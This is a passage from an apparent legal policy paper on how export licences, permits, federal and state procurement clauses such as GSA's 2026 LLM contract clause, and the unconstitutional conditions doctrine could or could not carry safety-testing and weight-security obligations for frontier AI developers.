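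Two laws are obstacles to charging for export licences. The Export Control Reform Act forbids any fee for submitting, processing or considering a licence application, and the Constitution bars taxes on goods exported from any state. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court held that the government could not collect a harbour charge on exports set as a percentage of the cargo's value. The charge was a tax, the Court reasoned, because it did not fairly match the services that exporters used. A charge of 25% of a chip's price looks more like a tax than the harbour charge did.

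The government could reply that the companies agreed to pay, or that the payment is for permission to sell rather than for processing an application. But a company that cannot sell without paying does not have much choice, and a ban on licence fees would mean little if officials could charge for the licence itself.

The January 2026 arrangement is easier to defend because the BIS rule contains no fee. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) reports that the government raised tariffs in parallel on imported semiconductors with the same performance thresholds. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), BIS still presumes denial for the same chips if they go to China from a third country. The chips must also pass a laboratory test in the United States. Chips made in Taiwan therefore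 have to enter the United States on their way to China, where customs officers can collect an import tariff as they enter.

Formally, an import tariff is neither a licence fee nor an export tax. A challenger would argue that courts should consider the licence rule and the tariff together, since the rule brings the chips into the country and the tariff then takes a share of their value. The government would answer that the test serves a separate purpose and that trade law allows tariffs on national security grounds. The exporters best placed to sue also profit from the sales, so they may prefer to pay the tariff.

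Congress has banned fees for export licences but has not specifically banned safety obligations as licence conditions. A condition about protecting or testing models would be easier to defend legally than a demand for revenue, provided that it served national security or foreign policy. Restrictions on what a developer may publish would also face First Amendment limits.

### What export licences miss

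A developer that installs chips in the United States and trains a model there exports nothing, so it needs no export licence, however dangerous the model is. Even the Diffusion rule put no new restrictions on foreign customers who used an American model over the internet. The November 2026 rule removed the specific export control on model weights, so a developer can now store a frontier model abroad without the licence that the Diffusion rule would have required.

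When an export licence is required, the applicant is often a chip seller. The licence terms then reach a developer only through the sale, just as the terms of a lease with Brookfield would reach the companies using its servers. Export conditions are therefore well suited to keeping American chips and models from foreign adversaries, but they are a poor way to make American developers test what they build at home.

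### Whether other permits could carry AI terms

Data centres may need other government permits, such as those for gas turbines, building on wetlands or connecting to the grid. An official could in theory add a model-testing duty to any of these, but the statute behind each permit limits what the official may consider.

| Permission | Who decides | What the decision is mainly about |
|---|---|---|
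| Air permit for turbines or generators | State agency or the Environmental Protection Agency | Emissions, air quality and pollution controls |
| Permit to fill wetlands | Army Corps of Engineers | Effects on waters, and the wider public interest |
| Nuclear reactor licence | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Safety and security of the reactor and its materials |
| Terms for interstate electricity transmission | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | Fair rates, equal treatment and reliability |

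The Army Corps has the broadest test. Its regulations have long listed "safety" and the "needs and welfare of the people" among the factors in a public-interest review, and a lawyer could argue that either phrase covers dangerous AI models. But the same regulations require permit conditions to relate directly to the effects of the proposed work, and filling a wetland affects flooding and wildlife the same way whether or not the building on it is used to train a frontier model.

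Broad statutory wording does not solve the problem either. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), civil rights groups wanted the federal energy regulator to ban employment discrimination by the companies it regulated. The Supreme Court held that "public interest" in the energy statutes was "not a broad license to promote the general public welfare". The regulator could consider discrimination where it affected the agency's own work, for example by raising companies' costs and therefore customers' rates. By the same reasoning, an energy regulator could require a data centre to protect the grid from sudden swings in its power demand, including those caused by AI training runs, but could not readily require tests for biological weapons risks.

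Environmental reviews give even less leverage. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions, but does not require a particular outcome or give an agency new power over a project. Agencies with a looser mandate can obtain broader commitments, as the Federal Communications Commission does when it approves mergers, but a data centre does not ordinarily need that kind of approval.

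Permits are also easier to challenge in court than export licences. Courts can review most federal permitting decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act and set them aside if an agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. A developer could challenge a testing condition in an air permit on that ground and would probably win.

Officials have somewhat more freedom over the order in which they process applications. An administration could promise faster permits to developers that agree to government testing, without changing the standard for approving any project. In the earlier example, Developer A valued the time saved at hundreds of millions of dollars. A company placed behind its rivals could still object that the agency had no lawful reason to put them first, and the agency would have a stronger defence if Congress had approved the order of priority.

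## The government as buyer: safety terms in procurement contracts

An agency buying a product decides what the product must do, so it has more freedom to set terms than an official issuing a permit, who can consider only what the permit statute allows. An agency ordering a chatbot can require it to protect confidential data and keep a record of its actions, much as it would require a truck to have working brakes. The government sets these terms under its proprietary power, and a developer that dislikes them can sell to other customers.

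Frontier developers already want government business. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, added products from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to its Multiple Award Schedule, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. The schedule is a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that federal, state and local agencies can order from. That month OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to the government for $1, so they stood to gain a foothold with a very large customer and the prospect of paid orders later.

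### From an executive order to a contractor's duty

A president's policy on AI purchases binds a company only once an official writes it into a contract. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) explains that agencies may buy only large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

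Trump left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management. OMB issued Memorandum M-26-04 on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to revise their purchasing policies. The memorandum mostly requires vendors to disclose how they build, train and modify their models, and it doesn't ban any particular model. Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) adds that vendors must disclose enough for the agency to judge compliance. The memorandum exempts national security systems, models under free open-source licences, and models that contractors use incidentally for administration.

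Individual agencies then instructed their purchasing staff. In an acquisition letter, the Department of Energy (2026) told its staff to include the two principles in all new solicitations and orders for LLMs.

GSA wrote a much broader contract clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, which covers data, security and model changes as well as bias. It issued the clause on 28 September 2026 as a class deviation, an authorised departure from standard procurement rules that an agency can apply to a whole class of contracts before formal rulemaking ends. Jeffrey Koses, GSA's senior procurement executive, explained how such deviations work in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (2026). Contracting officers, who sign contracts for the government, may use new text immediately and must use it in new solicitations from its effective date, which was 19 October for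 this clause. They may also add it to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration", meaning that the company must get something in return.

Bidders learn of the clause from the solicitation, and a company takes on the clause's duties when it wins a contract that includes it. The company must then pass some of those duties on to its subcontractors. GSA updates schedule contracts in bulk, and The Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that GSA plans to add the clause through a revision called Solicitation Refresh 34.

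The class deviation let GSA finish this process before completing a rulemaking. Procurement law generally requires an agency to publish a significant purchasing policy for comment before it takes effect, except in urgent circumstances. GSA took comments on two drafts and warned in June, in its *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), that a deviation might follow. Lawyers disagreed about whether that was enough. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Jessica Tillipman of George Washington University said industry had been given an adequate chance to respond, but Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation thought GSA "should have done this properly in the first place".

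### Three versions of one clause

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), had changed a great deal by September. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) compares it with the June version, and Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) covers the September changes.

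| Subject | March draft | June draft | September clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any contract for AI capabilities | LLMs that process government data, unless incidental or built into a common product | LLMs that are a "material feature" of the purchase and directly receive or produce government data |
| Government's licence | "Any lawful Government purpose" | Only the work defined in the contract or order | A licence to use the model |
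| Security incidents | Report within 72 hours, even if only suspected | Report within 72 hours, including incidents at suppliers handling government data | Report within 72 hours if government data may be affected |
| Weaker safety guardrails | Notice within 7 days | Notice within 7 days | Notice within 7 days |
| Planned major changes | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice |
| Political content | No "ideological dogmas", with diversity policies as the example | No partisan judgments added through training, prompts or settings | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
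| Suspending use | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | At any time |

Most of the clause is about data. The government owns its inputs to the model and the model's outputs, and ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that contractors may not use that data to train models or inform advertising, or sell it to third parties. They must also keep it separate from other customers' data and delete it when the contract ends. These terms protect citizens' records and official secrets, but they would not stop a model from helping somebody make a weapon.

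The political terms shrank the most. The September clause drops the list of unbiased AI principles, though contractors must still supply documents about those principles on request. The government keeps the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase McSherry said could mean different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that an administration could still use the accuracy standard to pressure a vendor, but that the shorter text left less room to do so.

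### The terms that concern safety

The seven-day notice about guardrails is the closest the clause comes to a safety obligation like those in the Senate testing bill. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, a contractor must report any "material change that materially increases" bias, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or reduces the model's performance or truthfulness. The duty applies even if the contractor had a good commercial reason for the change. The notice gives an agency a chance to stop using a model before a weakened safeguard causes harm.

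But the notice requirement sets no minimum level of safety. A vendor with poor guardrails from the start has nothing to report, and one that weakens good guardrails complies by reporting the change. Vendors also have to detect a problem before they can report it. Letson and colleagues point out that model updates often change performance subtly, so vendors will need monitoring that can detect these changes and staff who can report them within a week.

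The incident term covers only security incidents that may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data, such as a stolen password that exposes agency files. It probably does not cover a model that gives an employee dangerous medical advice, unless the model also damages government records. Contractors must send daily updates until they resolve an incident. They must also preserve evidence for 90 days, according to The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026).

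The clause also helps agencies supervise what a model does. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describes the contractor's duty to provide "commercially reasonable means" of human oversight, intervention and traceability. A system that works through several steps, such as searching documents and then acting on them, must provide a summary of its recorded steps in an audit trail. An agency could use this trail to find where an automated decision went wrong, although the contractor does not have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

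GSA reserved the right to run its own automated tests for safety, bias and truthfulness. The June draft let it keep the test questions secret, which would make it harder for a vendor to tune a model to them. The tests, like those in the Senate bill, have no pass mark, but an agency that dislikes the results can suspend use of the model without proving a breach. The June draft also let contractors withhold source code and model weights, which a developer would have to hand over on request under the Senate bill.

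The March draft described the tests as covering the system "as deployed and configured for government users". A developer often sells one model in several configurations, with different filters and instructions, so the tests would also miss safety problems that the Senate bill would catch, namely those found only in the public version.

The March and June drafts also contained a term that could reduce safety. It barred the model from refusing requests on the basis of the contractor's "discretionary policies", although GSA could not demand retraining or changes to the weights. Suppose a developer trains its model to decline questions about nerve agents and also runs a separate filter that blocks them. The trained refusal could stay, since removing it would require changing the weights. The filter would be harder to defend if the developer had added it as company policy. Mondaq's *The General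 Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation* (2026) gives the government's side, which is that an agency wants what it paid for without a vendor's commercial or political concerns getting in the way.

### Which companies the duties reach

When an agency buys a product built on another company's model, the contract may reach the model's developer only through the seller, much as a federal land lease may reach a developer only through the owner of a building. The March draft made the main contractor responsible for every supplier of the AI system. In June, GSA wrote separate clauses for model developers, operators, integrators and service providers. The September clause applies instead to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the system, and only if they handle government data.

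Nvidia had argued for this approach, and its external affairs chief, Bruce Andrews, wrote that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That makes sense for privacy, since a company that never sees government data cannot leak it, but it works less well for safety. If a developer licensed its model to an integrator that ran it on its own servers, the developer would handle no government data. The integrator would then have to report weakened guardrails, even though it had not trained the model and did not know what had changed.

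The integrator can ask the developer for a contractual promise to share such information. A large developer may refuse, because one integrator's business matters little to it. The September clause requires "best efforts" in vetting subcontractors and allows contractors to rely on attestations, so an integrator could formally comply while knowing very little about the model.

If GSA ends a contract for cause, the contractor may have to pay to remove the system. The September clause caps that liability at 25% of the affected order. On a $4 million order, the cap would be $1 million, equal to the Senate bill's minimum fine for one day. A frontier developer would care more about losing access to federal customers than about this liability.

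### Two different instructions to the Pentagon

The Pentagon received two instructions with different aims. In one, a memorandum on AI strategy dated 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into the department's contracts for AI services within 180 days. The term prevents a developer from using its contract or its own policies to forbid lawful military uses, even ones it considers reckless.

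Supporters of an "all lawful purposes" term argue that elected officials and military commanders should decide how the armed forces fight, and that a supplier should not be able to veto an operation. Opponents argue that the law often lags behind the technology. A developer may also know better than its customer when a model is too unreliable for a task, and a limit in the contract lets it act on that knowledge. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) links GSA's March draft to the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic accept the term, a dispute that went to court.

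Congress gave the other instruction in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets military policy. It told the department to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it acquires, and to write them into its contracts. The framework covers model weights and must address theft, tampering and insider threats. This is a safety obligation in the sense used here, though its purpose is to keep models from adversaries and it does not limit how the military uses them.

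The security duty could protect people who never deal with the Pentagon. If a developer keeps one set of weights for all its customers, the security required for the military protects the weights everyone else uses too. But a developer could avoid some of the cost by giving the military a separate copy on a secure network and leaving the commercial copy under weaker protection. To prevent this, the contract would have to cover every copy of the model.

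Hegseth's memorandum is easier to withdraw than the statute. But the department still has to write the detailed security terms, so a reluctant secretary could delay them or write weak ones.

### How far the Procurement Act lets a president go

A president who wants the same safety term in every agency's contracts usually relies on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, known as the Procurement Act. Its stated purpose is to give the government an "economical and efficient" system for buying and supplying goods and services, and it lets the president prescribe policies that he "considers necessary" to carry it out. Courts disagree about how broad this authority is.

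The broad reading comes from *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979). President Carter had required large contractors to certify that they followed his wage and price guidelines, which were voluntary for everyone else. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the policy because it had a sufficiently close nexus, or link, to economy and efficiency, since lower prices across contractors' businesses would probably reduce what the government paid. The judges added that they were not writing "a blank check for the President to fill in at his will".

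In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the same court limited that power. President Clinton had barred agencies from contracting with employers that permanently replaced striking workers. The government argued that such employers were less reliable suppliers. The court held that federal labour law gave employers the right to hire permanent replacements and that the president could not use contracts to take that right away. It also saw the order as regulation, because the order set policy for thousands of companies and millions of workers. Under *Reich*, a procurement order is invalid if it conflicts with another statute, even if it might make purchasing more efficient.

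Other courts faced the question in 2021, when President Biden required contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19. Three appeals courts kept the mandate blocked for parties that had challenged it. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that the Act lets a president improve the government's own purchasing system but does not let him regulate contractors' workers to make them more efficient. The Fifth Circuit held that a policy of such importance needed clear approval from Congress. The Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate in 2023 but vacated its decision after Biden withdrew the policy.

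Courts also split over Biden's $15 minimum wage for contractors, although this time the government won more often. The Tenth Circuit upheld the wage in 2024, even for companies that ran rafting trips on federal land under permits and sold nothing to the government. The Fifth Circuit upheld it in 2025, less than three years after ruling against the vaccine mandate. Its two decisions may be compatible, since setting pay on government contracts is closer to ordinary purchasing than deciding workers' medical care. The Ninth Circuit rejected the wage in 2024. It held that the Procurement Act's statement of purpose did not itself give the president power, so he had to rely on one of the operative provisions.

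A procurement contract could require a developer to test the model it sells to an agency for security flaws and dangerous failures. A broader clause could require any developer that sells to the government to submit all its frontier models to CAISI, including models that no agency buys.

| Reading of the Act | Test the model being bought | Test every model the vendor makes |
|---|---|---|
| Close link to economy and efficiency (*Kahn*) | Valid, since a faulty product wastes money | Arguable, if a dangerous model elsewhere makes the vendor unreliable |
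| Only the government's own purchasing system (Sixth Circuit) | Valid | Probably invalid |
| Clear approval for major policies (Fifth Circuit) | Probably not a major policy | Uncertain; depends on the cost and the number of firms covered |
| Must carry out an operative provision (Ninth Circuit) | Probably valid, as a product specification | Probably invalid |
| No conflict with another statute (*Reich*) | Valid unless Congress has protected the vendor's choice | Same, but a conflict is more likely |

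The first clause survives nearly every reading because it resembles any other product requirement. Order 14319 has a similar advantage, since it sets standards for models the government buys, but a term about political content raises constitutional questions that a security test does not. The second clause is much closer to a licensing system for AI. If Congress passed a testing law that left out some models, a developer could cite *Reich* to argue that the president may not add them through contracts.

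Developers are also more likely to accept the narrow clause. Suppose, with invented figures, that federal sales bring a developer $150 million a year in profit. If the contract requires testing only the government's version, which costs $20 million, the developer signs. If it requires testing every model, which delays commercial releases and costs $400 million, the developer gives up the federal business. A president who used contracts to regulate the whole company would therefore have fewer willing vendors, as well as a weaker legal case.

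An agency can also write safety terms without a presidential order, under its own purchasing authority. GSA's clause shows that this can work, but other procurement laws limit the terms. Under federal competition law, an agency may include restrictive conditions only as far as its needs require or a statute authorises. A bidder that thinks a clause goes too far can formally challenge it in a bid protest before bids are due. Agencies are also supposed to follow ordinary commercial terms when they buy commercial products. Vendors raised this objection to GSA's June draft, but the September clause still overrides their standard agreements.

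### States as buyers

A state that buys AI can set contract terms even where it could not impose them by law, mainly because of the market participant doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts treat a state that buys or sells in a market as they would a private business. The Supreme Court developed the doctrine in cases about the Commerce Clause, which generally stops states from discriminating against out-of-state business. In *Reeves v. Stake* (1980), the Court let South Dakota reserve cement from a state-owned plant for its own residents during a shortage.

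A similar distinction applies to preemption, the power of federal law to displace state law. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down Wisconsin's policy of refusing to buy from companies that had violated federal labour law three times in five years. Although the state acted through its purchasing, it was punishing companies for conduct that Congress had assigned a federal board to police, rather than seeking better goods or lower prices.

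The Court reached a different result in *Boston Harbor* (1993). A Massachusetts agency cleaning up the harbour required its contractors to accept a labour agreement that banned strikes on the project. The Court allowed this because a private owner might well have done the same to finish the work on time. The fact that Congress had displaced state labour regulation did not mean it had stopped a state from managing its own construction project.

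Under these cases, a state barred from regulating AI developers could still set terms for the AI it buys. Suppose Congress forbade states to require safety tests for frontier models. A state health agency buying a model to sort benefit applications could probably still demand test results for that model, because its errors would affect the agency's own work. If the agency refused to buy from any developer that had released an untested model anywhere in the country, its policy would look much more like Wisconsin's. A court would ask whether the condition served the agency's needs as a buyer or punished the developer for conduct unrelated to the purchase.

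In September 2023, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order directing state agencies to develop guidelines for buying generative AI. Purchasing terms of this kind are legally secure if they concern the tools that state employees and residents will use, but more open to challenge if the state tries to control what happens after a sale. In *South-Central Timber v. Wunnicke* (1984), four justices concluded that Alaska could not require buyers of its timber to process it in the state, because Alaska did not take part in the processing market.

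State and local governments can also benefit from federal terms without negotiating their own. GSA's March draft defined the "Government" as any entity authorised to buy through GSA, which includes them for some purchases. A city ordering a chatbot from the GSA schedule could therefore receive notice of weakened guardrails under the federal clause. The clause's weaknesses would also affect the city, unless it could negotiate additional terms in its own order.

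The doctrine does not protect states if Congress limits their purchasing. Massachusetts restricted its purchases from companies that did business in Burma, and the Supreme Court struck down the restriction in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) because it interfered with federal sanctions policy. A federal AI law could limit state contracts in the same way, though the main federal proposal so far would not limit them. In December 2025, President Trump ordered his advisers to draft legislation displacing state AI laws but told them not to propose preempting lawful state rules on government procurement and use of AI.

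## The unconstitutional conditions doctrine applied to AI safety terms

A safety term can fall within an agency's statutory authority and still violate the Constitution. Under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, the government may not make a benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right, even where it could refuse the benefit outright. The doctrine limits Congress, presidents and states. AI developers would use it mainly to protect their speech and property, including trade secrets.

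### Why the power to refuse does not allow any terms

No developer has a right to lease land at Fort Bliss. Suppose the Army offers it only to developers that promise not to criticise the Army. A developer that refuses is no worse off than if the Army had offered nothing. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a Massachusetts judge, reasoned this way in 1892 when he wrote that a policeman might have a right to talk politics but had no right to be a policeman.

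The Supreme Court gave the modern answer in *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972). Robert Sindermann taught at a state college in Texas on one-year contracts. He led a teachers' association, testified before the legislature and publicly opposed the college's regents, who then declined to renew his contract. The Court held that his lack of formal tenure did not defeat his free speech claim. Even when a person has no right to a benefit, it wrote, "there are some reasons upon which the government may not rely". Otherwise officials could withhold jobs to suppress speech that they could not ban directly. Sindermann still had to prove that the regents had acted because of his criticism. By the same rule, the Army could reject a developer for offering too little rent, but not for testifying in favour of the Senate testing bill.

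The Court in *Perry* did not explain how to tell a forbidden condition from an ordinary one. In *Unconstitutional Conditions and the Distribution of Liberty* (1989), the law professor Kathleen Sullivan called the rule "a doctrine in search of a theory" and rejected the usual explanations, including the idea that it stops the government from coercing people into giving up rights. She argued that an offer coerces people only if it leaves them worse off than they were entitled to expect, and nobody is entitled to expect a discretionary benefit. She also thought the coercion test too narrow, because the First Amendment protects speakers from much milder pressure.

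Another explanation is that a condition must be germane, or related to the benefit's purpose. But legislatures often bundle unrelated measures for legitimate reasons, and a closely related condition can still damage a right. For example, a lease term that barred a tenant from discussing data-centre accidents would be related to the lease but would restrict the tenant's speech. Sullivan also rejected the idea that people can never trade away constitutional rights, since rights such as free speech exist to protect people's choices. She thought the issue was whether people could trade those rights to the government.

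She proposed asking instead how a condition changes the balance of power between the government and citizens, and among citizens. A condition gives the government more power when people have few private alternatives to the benefit. On this view, the same term could do more harm in an export licence, which only the government can grant, than in a federal lease, which competes with private sites. A condition can also leave people who depend on the government with fewer rights than everyone else. For example, a no-criticism term in a federal lease would silence a developer that needed the site but not one that didn't.

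In *Is There An Unconstitutional Conditions Doctrine?*, Sunstein (1989) doubted that any general theory would help and argued for examining each constitutional provision separately. Courts largely do this in practice, so the outcome for an AI safety term depends heavily on which right it affects.

### Speech inside and outside a government programme

The government can decide what its own money pays for. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), clinics challenged the rules for federal family planning grants. The rules barred funded projects from advocating abortion and required clinics to keep those projects physically and financially separate from any that did. The Supreme Court upheld the rules because the clinics could still advocate abortion through separate projects.

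The Court had reached a different result in *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984), where Congress had banned editorials by public broadcasters that took federal grants. A station that received 1% of its budget from the government could not broadcast an editorial even with its own money. The Court struck down the ban because it controlled speech that the grant did not fund.

The Supreme Court's *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2013) turned this distinction into a test. Congress had funded groups fighting HIV/AIDS abroad on the condition that they not spend the money promoting prostitution and that they adopt a policy opposing it. The groups accepted the spending limit but challenged the policy requirement, which they feared would alienate some host governments and make it harder to work with prostitutes. The Court held, by six votes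 to two, that the government may define the activities it pays for but may not use funding to regulate speech outside the programme. The policy requirement did regulate outside speech, because a group could not profess a belief in its funded work and then contradict it "on its own time and dime".

The government suggested that the groups could express other views through affiliates. The Court answered that a separate affiliate would not be speaking for the group, and that a closely identified one would make the group look hypocritical. It also admitted that the line between what is inside and outside a programme is "hardly clear", because Congress can write the disputed condition into the programme's definition.

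Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought the line had little to do with free speech. He argued that the government may choose partners who share its aims, and that federal money frees a group's other funds to work against those aims. He would have asked whether the required view was relevant to the programme. Under that test, an AI safety programme could require its grantees to affirm that AI is dangerous, which the majority's approach would probably forbid.

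A condition that affects conduct is much easier to defend. Many law schools restricted military recruiters because the armed forces excluded openly gay people. Congress responded by denying certain federal funds to an entire university if any part of it gave military recruiters worse access than other employers. The Supreme Court upheld the condition 8–0 in *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights, Inc.* (2006), usually called *FAIR*. The Court reasoned that a funding condition cannot be unconstitutional if Congress could impose the same duty directly. Letting recruiters in was conduct, and the schools remained free to protest against them.

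Under *FAIR*, a court can often decide a case about a condition by asking whether a statute could impose the same duty. If it could, the condition is valid under the First Amendment even if it reaches beyond the benefit. Otherwise, the outcome depends on whether the condition applies inside or outside the programme.

### Contractors who criticise their customer

Keen Umbehr hauled trash for a Kansas county and often criticised its commissioners over landfill fees and secret meetings, among other things. They ended his contract, and he sued. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing an existing contract in retaliation for speech.

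The Court borrowed its test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), which concerned a teacher dismissed after a newspaper published his letter criticising the school board. Under *Pickering* balancing, a court weighs the speaker's interest in commenting on a matter of public concern against the government's interest in running its services well. The contractor must first show that the speech motivated the termination. The government wins if it proves that it would have ended the contract even without the speech.

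Judges give the government more latitude in these cases because it is using contractual power. If the county had used its sovereign power to punish Umbehr for political speech, it would have had to meet strict scrutiny by showing that its action was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The Court did not decide whether bidders and new applicants have the same protection as existing contractors, so a developer that loses a contract after criticising an agency has a clearer claim than one that never had one.

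### Property and trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a state agency would allow a couple to build a larger beach house only if they let the public walk across their land along the shore. The agency said the house would block the view of the sea. The Supreme Court held that the condition was a taking because a path along the beach did nothing for people looking from the road. As Sullivan notes, the majority suggested that requiring a public viewing spot would have been acceptable. The condition needed a nexus, or connection, to the harm that justified regulating the building.

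*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a limit on the size of the demand. An Oregon city told a shop owner that she could expand only if she gave up land for a drainage area and a cycle path. The Supreme Court held that such a demand must be roughly proportional to the effects of the project, and that the city had not shown this. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), a Florida agency had denied a landowner a permit after he refused its demands, which included paying for work on public wetlands elsewhere. According to SCOTUSblog's *Opinion recap*, the justices ruled five to four that both rules also cover denied permits and demands for money.

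Suppose a new data centre will cause 30% of the extra traffic on a road that would cost $10 million to widen. The city could probably require the company to pay $3 million towards the widening. Demanding the whole $10 million would be disproportionate. Demanding $3 million to fund an AI safety institute would lack a nexus, unless the city could persuade a court that dangerous models are an effect of the building.

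These rules protect people who need permission to use their own land. They probably would not govern a lease at Fort Bliss, where the Army owns the land and the tenant has no right to build before signing the lease. They also concern demands for property or money, and a duty to guard a server room is ordinarily neither.

The Supreme Court addressed trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) safety data to register their products, and Monsanto challenged the agency's power to use or disclose its data. The Court treated the trade secrets as property, but whether disclosure was a taking depended on what the law had promised when the company submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so disclosing data from those years could require compensation. Companies that submitted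 data later knew that the agency could disclose it and accepted that risk in exchange for registration. Disclosing their data was not a taking as long as the conditions were rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) limits this reasoning. A federal programme required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47% in one season, as a condition of selling the rest. The government relied on *Monsanto*, but the Supreme Court held that selling raisins was not a special benefit for which growers had to surrender property. The Court distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about disclosing the hazards of dangerous chemicals.

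### Protecting model weights

A term that requires a tenant to encrypt model weights, vet staff and restrict access to servers regulates conduct. Complying costs money but doesn't give the government any of the tenant's property. Congress could impose the same duty on every frontier developer, so under *FAIR* the term would almost certainly be valid, even if it covered models unconnected with the benefit.

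The difficult case is a developer that wants to publish its weights, which a duty to keep all weights secret would forbid. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code, and a developer could argue that weights deserve the same protection because researchers share and study them. The government could answer that people read source code, whereas weights are billions of numbers that people mostly use to run a model. The Supreme Court has not decided which view is right. An agency could avoid the question by exempting published weights, as the Diffusion rule did, but then the term would not cover a dangerous open model.

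### Giving evaluators access

*FAIR* is the closest precedent for a term that lets government evaluators test a model. A developer that admits the evaluators does not have to endorse their findings and can publish a reply. The developer has to engage in some speech to explain its system to them, but law schools also had to send emails on behalf of recruiters, and the Supreme Court treated those emails as incidental to regulating conduct.

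The Constitution also restricts searches. In *Wyman v. James* (1971), the Supreme Court let New York stop welfare payments to a mother who refused home visits by a caseworker. A company that signs a lease with a defined right of inspection would have less reason to object, but a term allowing officials to search any of its offices at any time would be more doubtful. Requiring physical access can also amount to taking property. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) held that California had done this by requiring farms to admit union organisers, but the Court said governments may generally require access for health and safety inspections as a condition of a benefit such as a permit.

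The strongest objection would probably concern trade secrets, especially if the evaluators wanted a copy of the weights. Under *Monsanto*, the developer would probably lose if it knew before signing what it had to submit and how the agency could use it. If the agency promised confidentiality and then published the material, it might have to pay compensation, but a successful takings claim would not necessarily keep the information secret.

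*Horne* matters more if the government makes testing a condition of selling a model at all. Selling software is an ordinary business activity, not a benefit the government provides like a federal lease, so the government would have to argue that frontier models resemble pesticides more than raisins. Evidence that a model helps people make weapons would support that comparison, but the developer of a harmless model could dispute it.

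The government can also turn requests for testing into conditions without a new statute. Tillipman (2026) argues in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* that agencies can use procurement to impose a licensing mandate that Order 14409 disclaims. A clause requiring vendors to join the order's framework would probably satisfy the First Amendment if it required only access to their models. The Procurement Act would be a greater obstacle if the clause covered models that no agency was buying.

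A condition that lets an agency block a model's release is harder to defend than one that only lets it test the model. If publishing a model counts as speech, requiring official approval first would resemble a prior restraint, a ban imposed before publication, which courts rarely allow. An agency that wants a term more likely to survive a legal challenge could ask for 30 days of access and let the developer decide whether to release the model.

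### Publishing a safety framework

A safety framework is a company's account of how it will test models and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. Requiring a developer to publish one compels speech, and in *FAIR* the Supreme Court noted that compelled statements of fact, like compelled statements of opinion, receive First Amendment scrutiny.

That scrutiny can be lenient. Under *Zauderer* (1985), the government may require a business to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. A term requiring a developer to publish which tests it runs, and their results, would probably pass. But in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply this test to a California law that made pregnancy clinics advertise state services, including abortion. A term requiring a company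 to declare that advanced AI threatens humanity would resemble the pledge against prostitution and almost certainly fail.

Most frameworks mix fact and opinion. A company can report as a fact that it ran a test, but must make a judgement to say which risks are unacceptable. A federal appeals court relied on a similar distinction in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) when it ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. The government would have a better case if it asked each developer to publish the rules it follows without prescribing them. But a developer with weak rules could then comply by publishing them.

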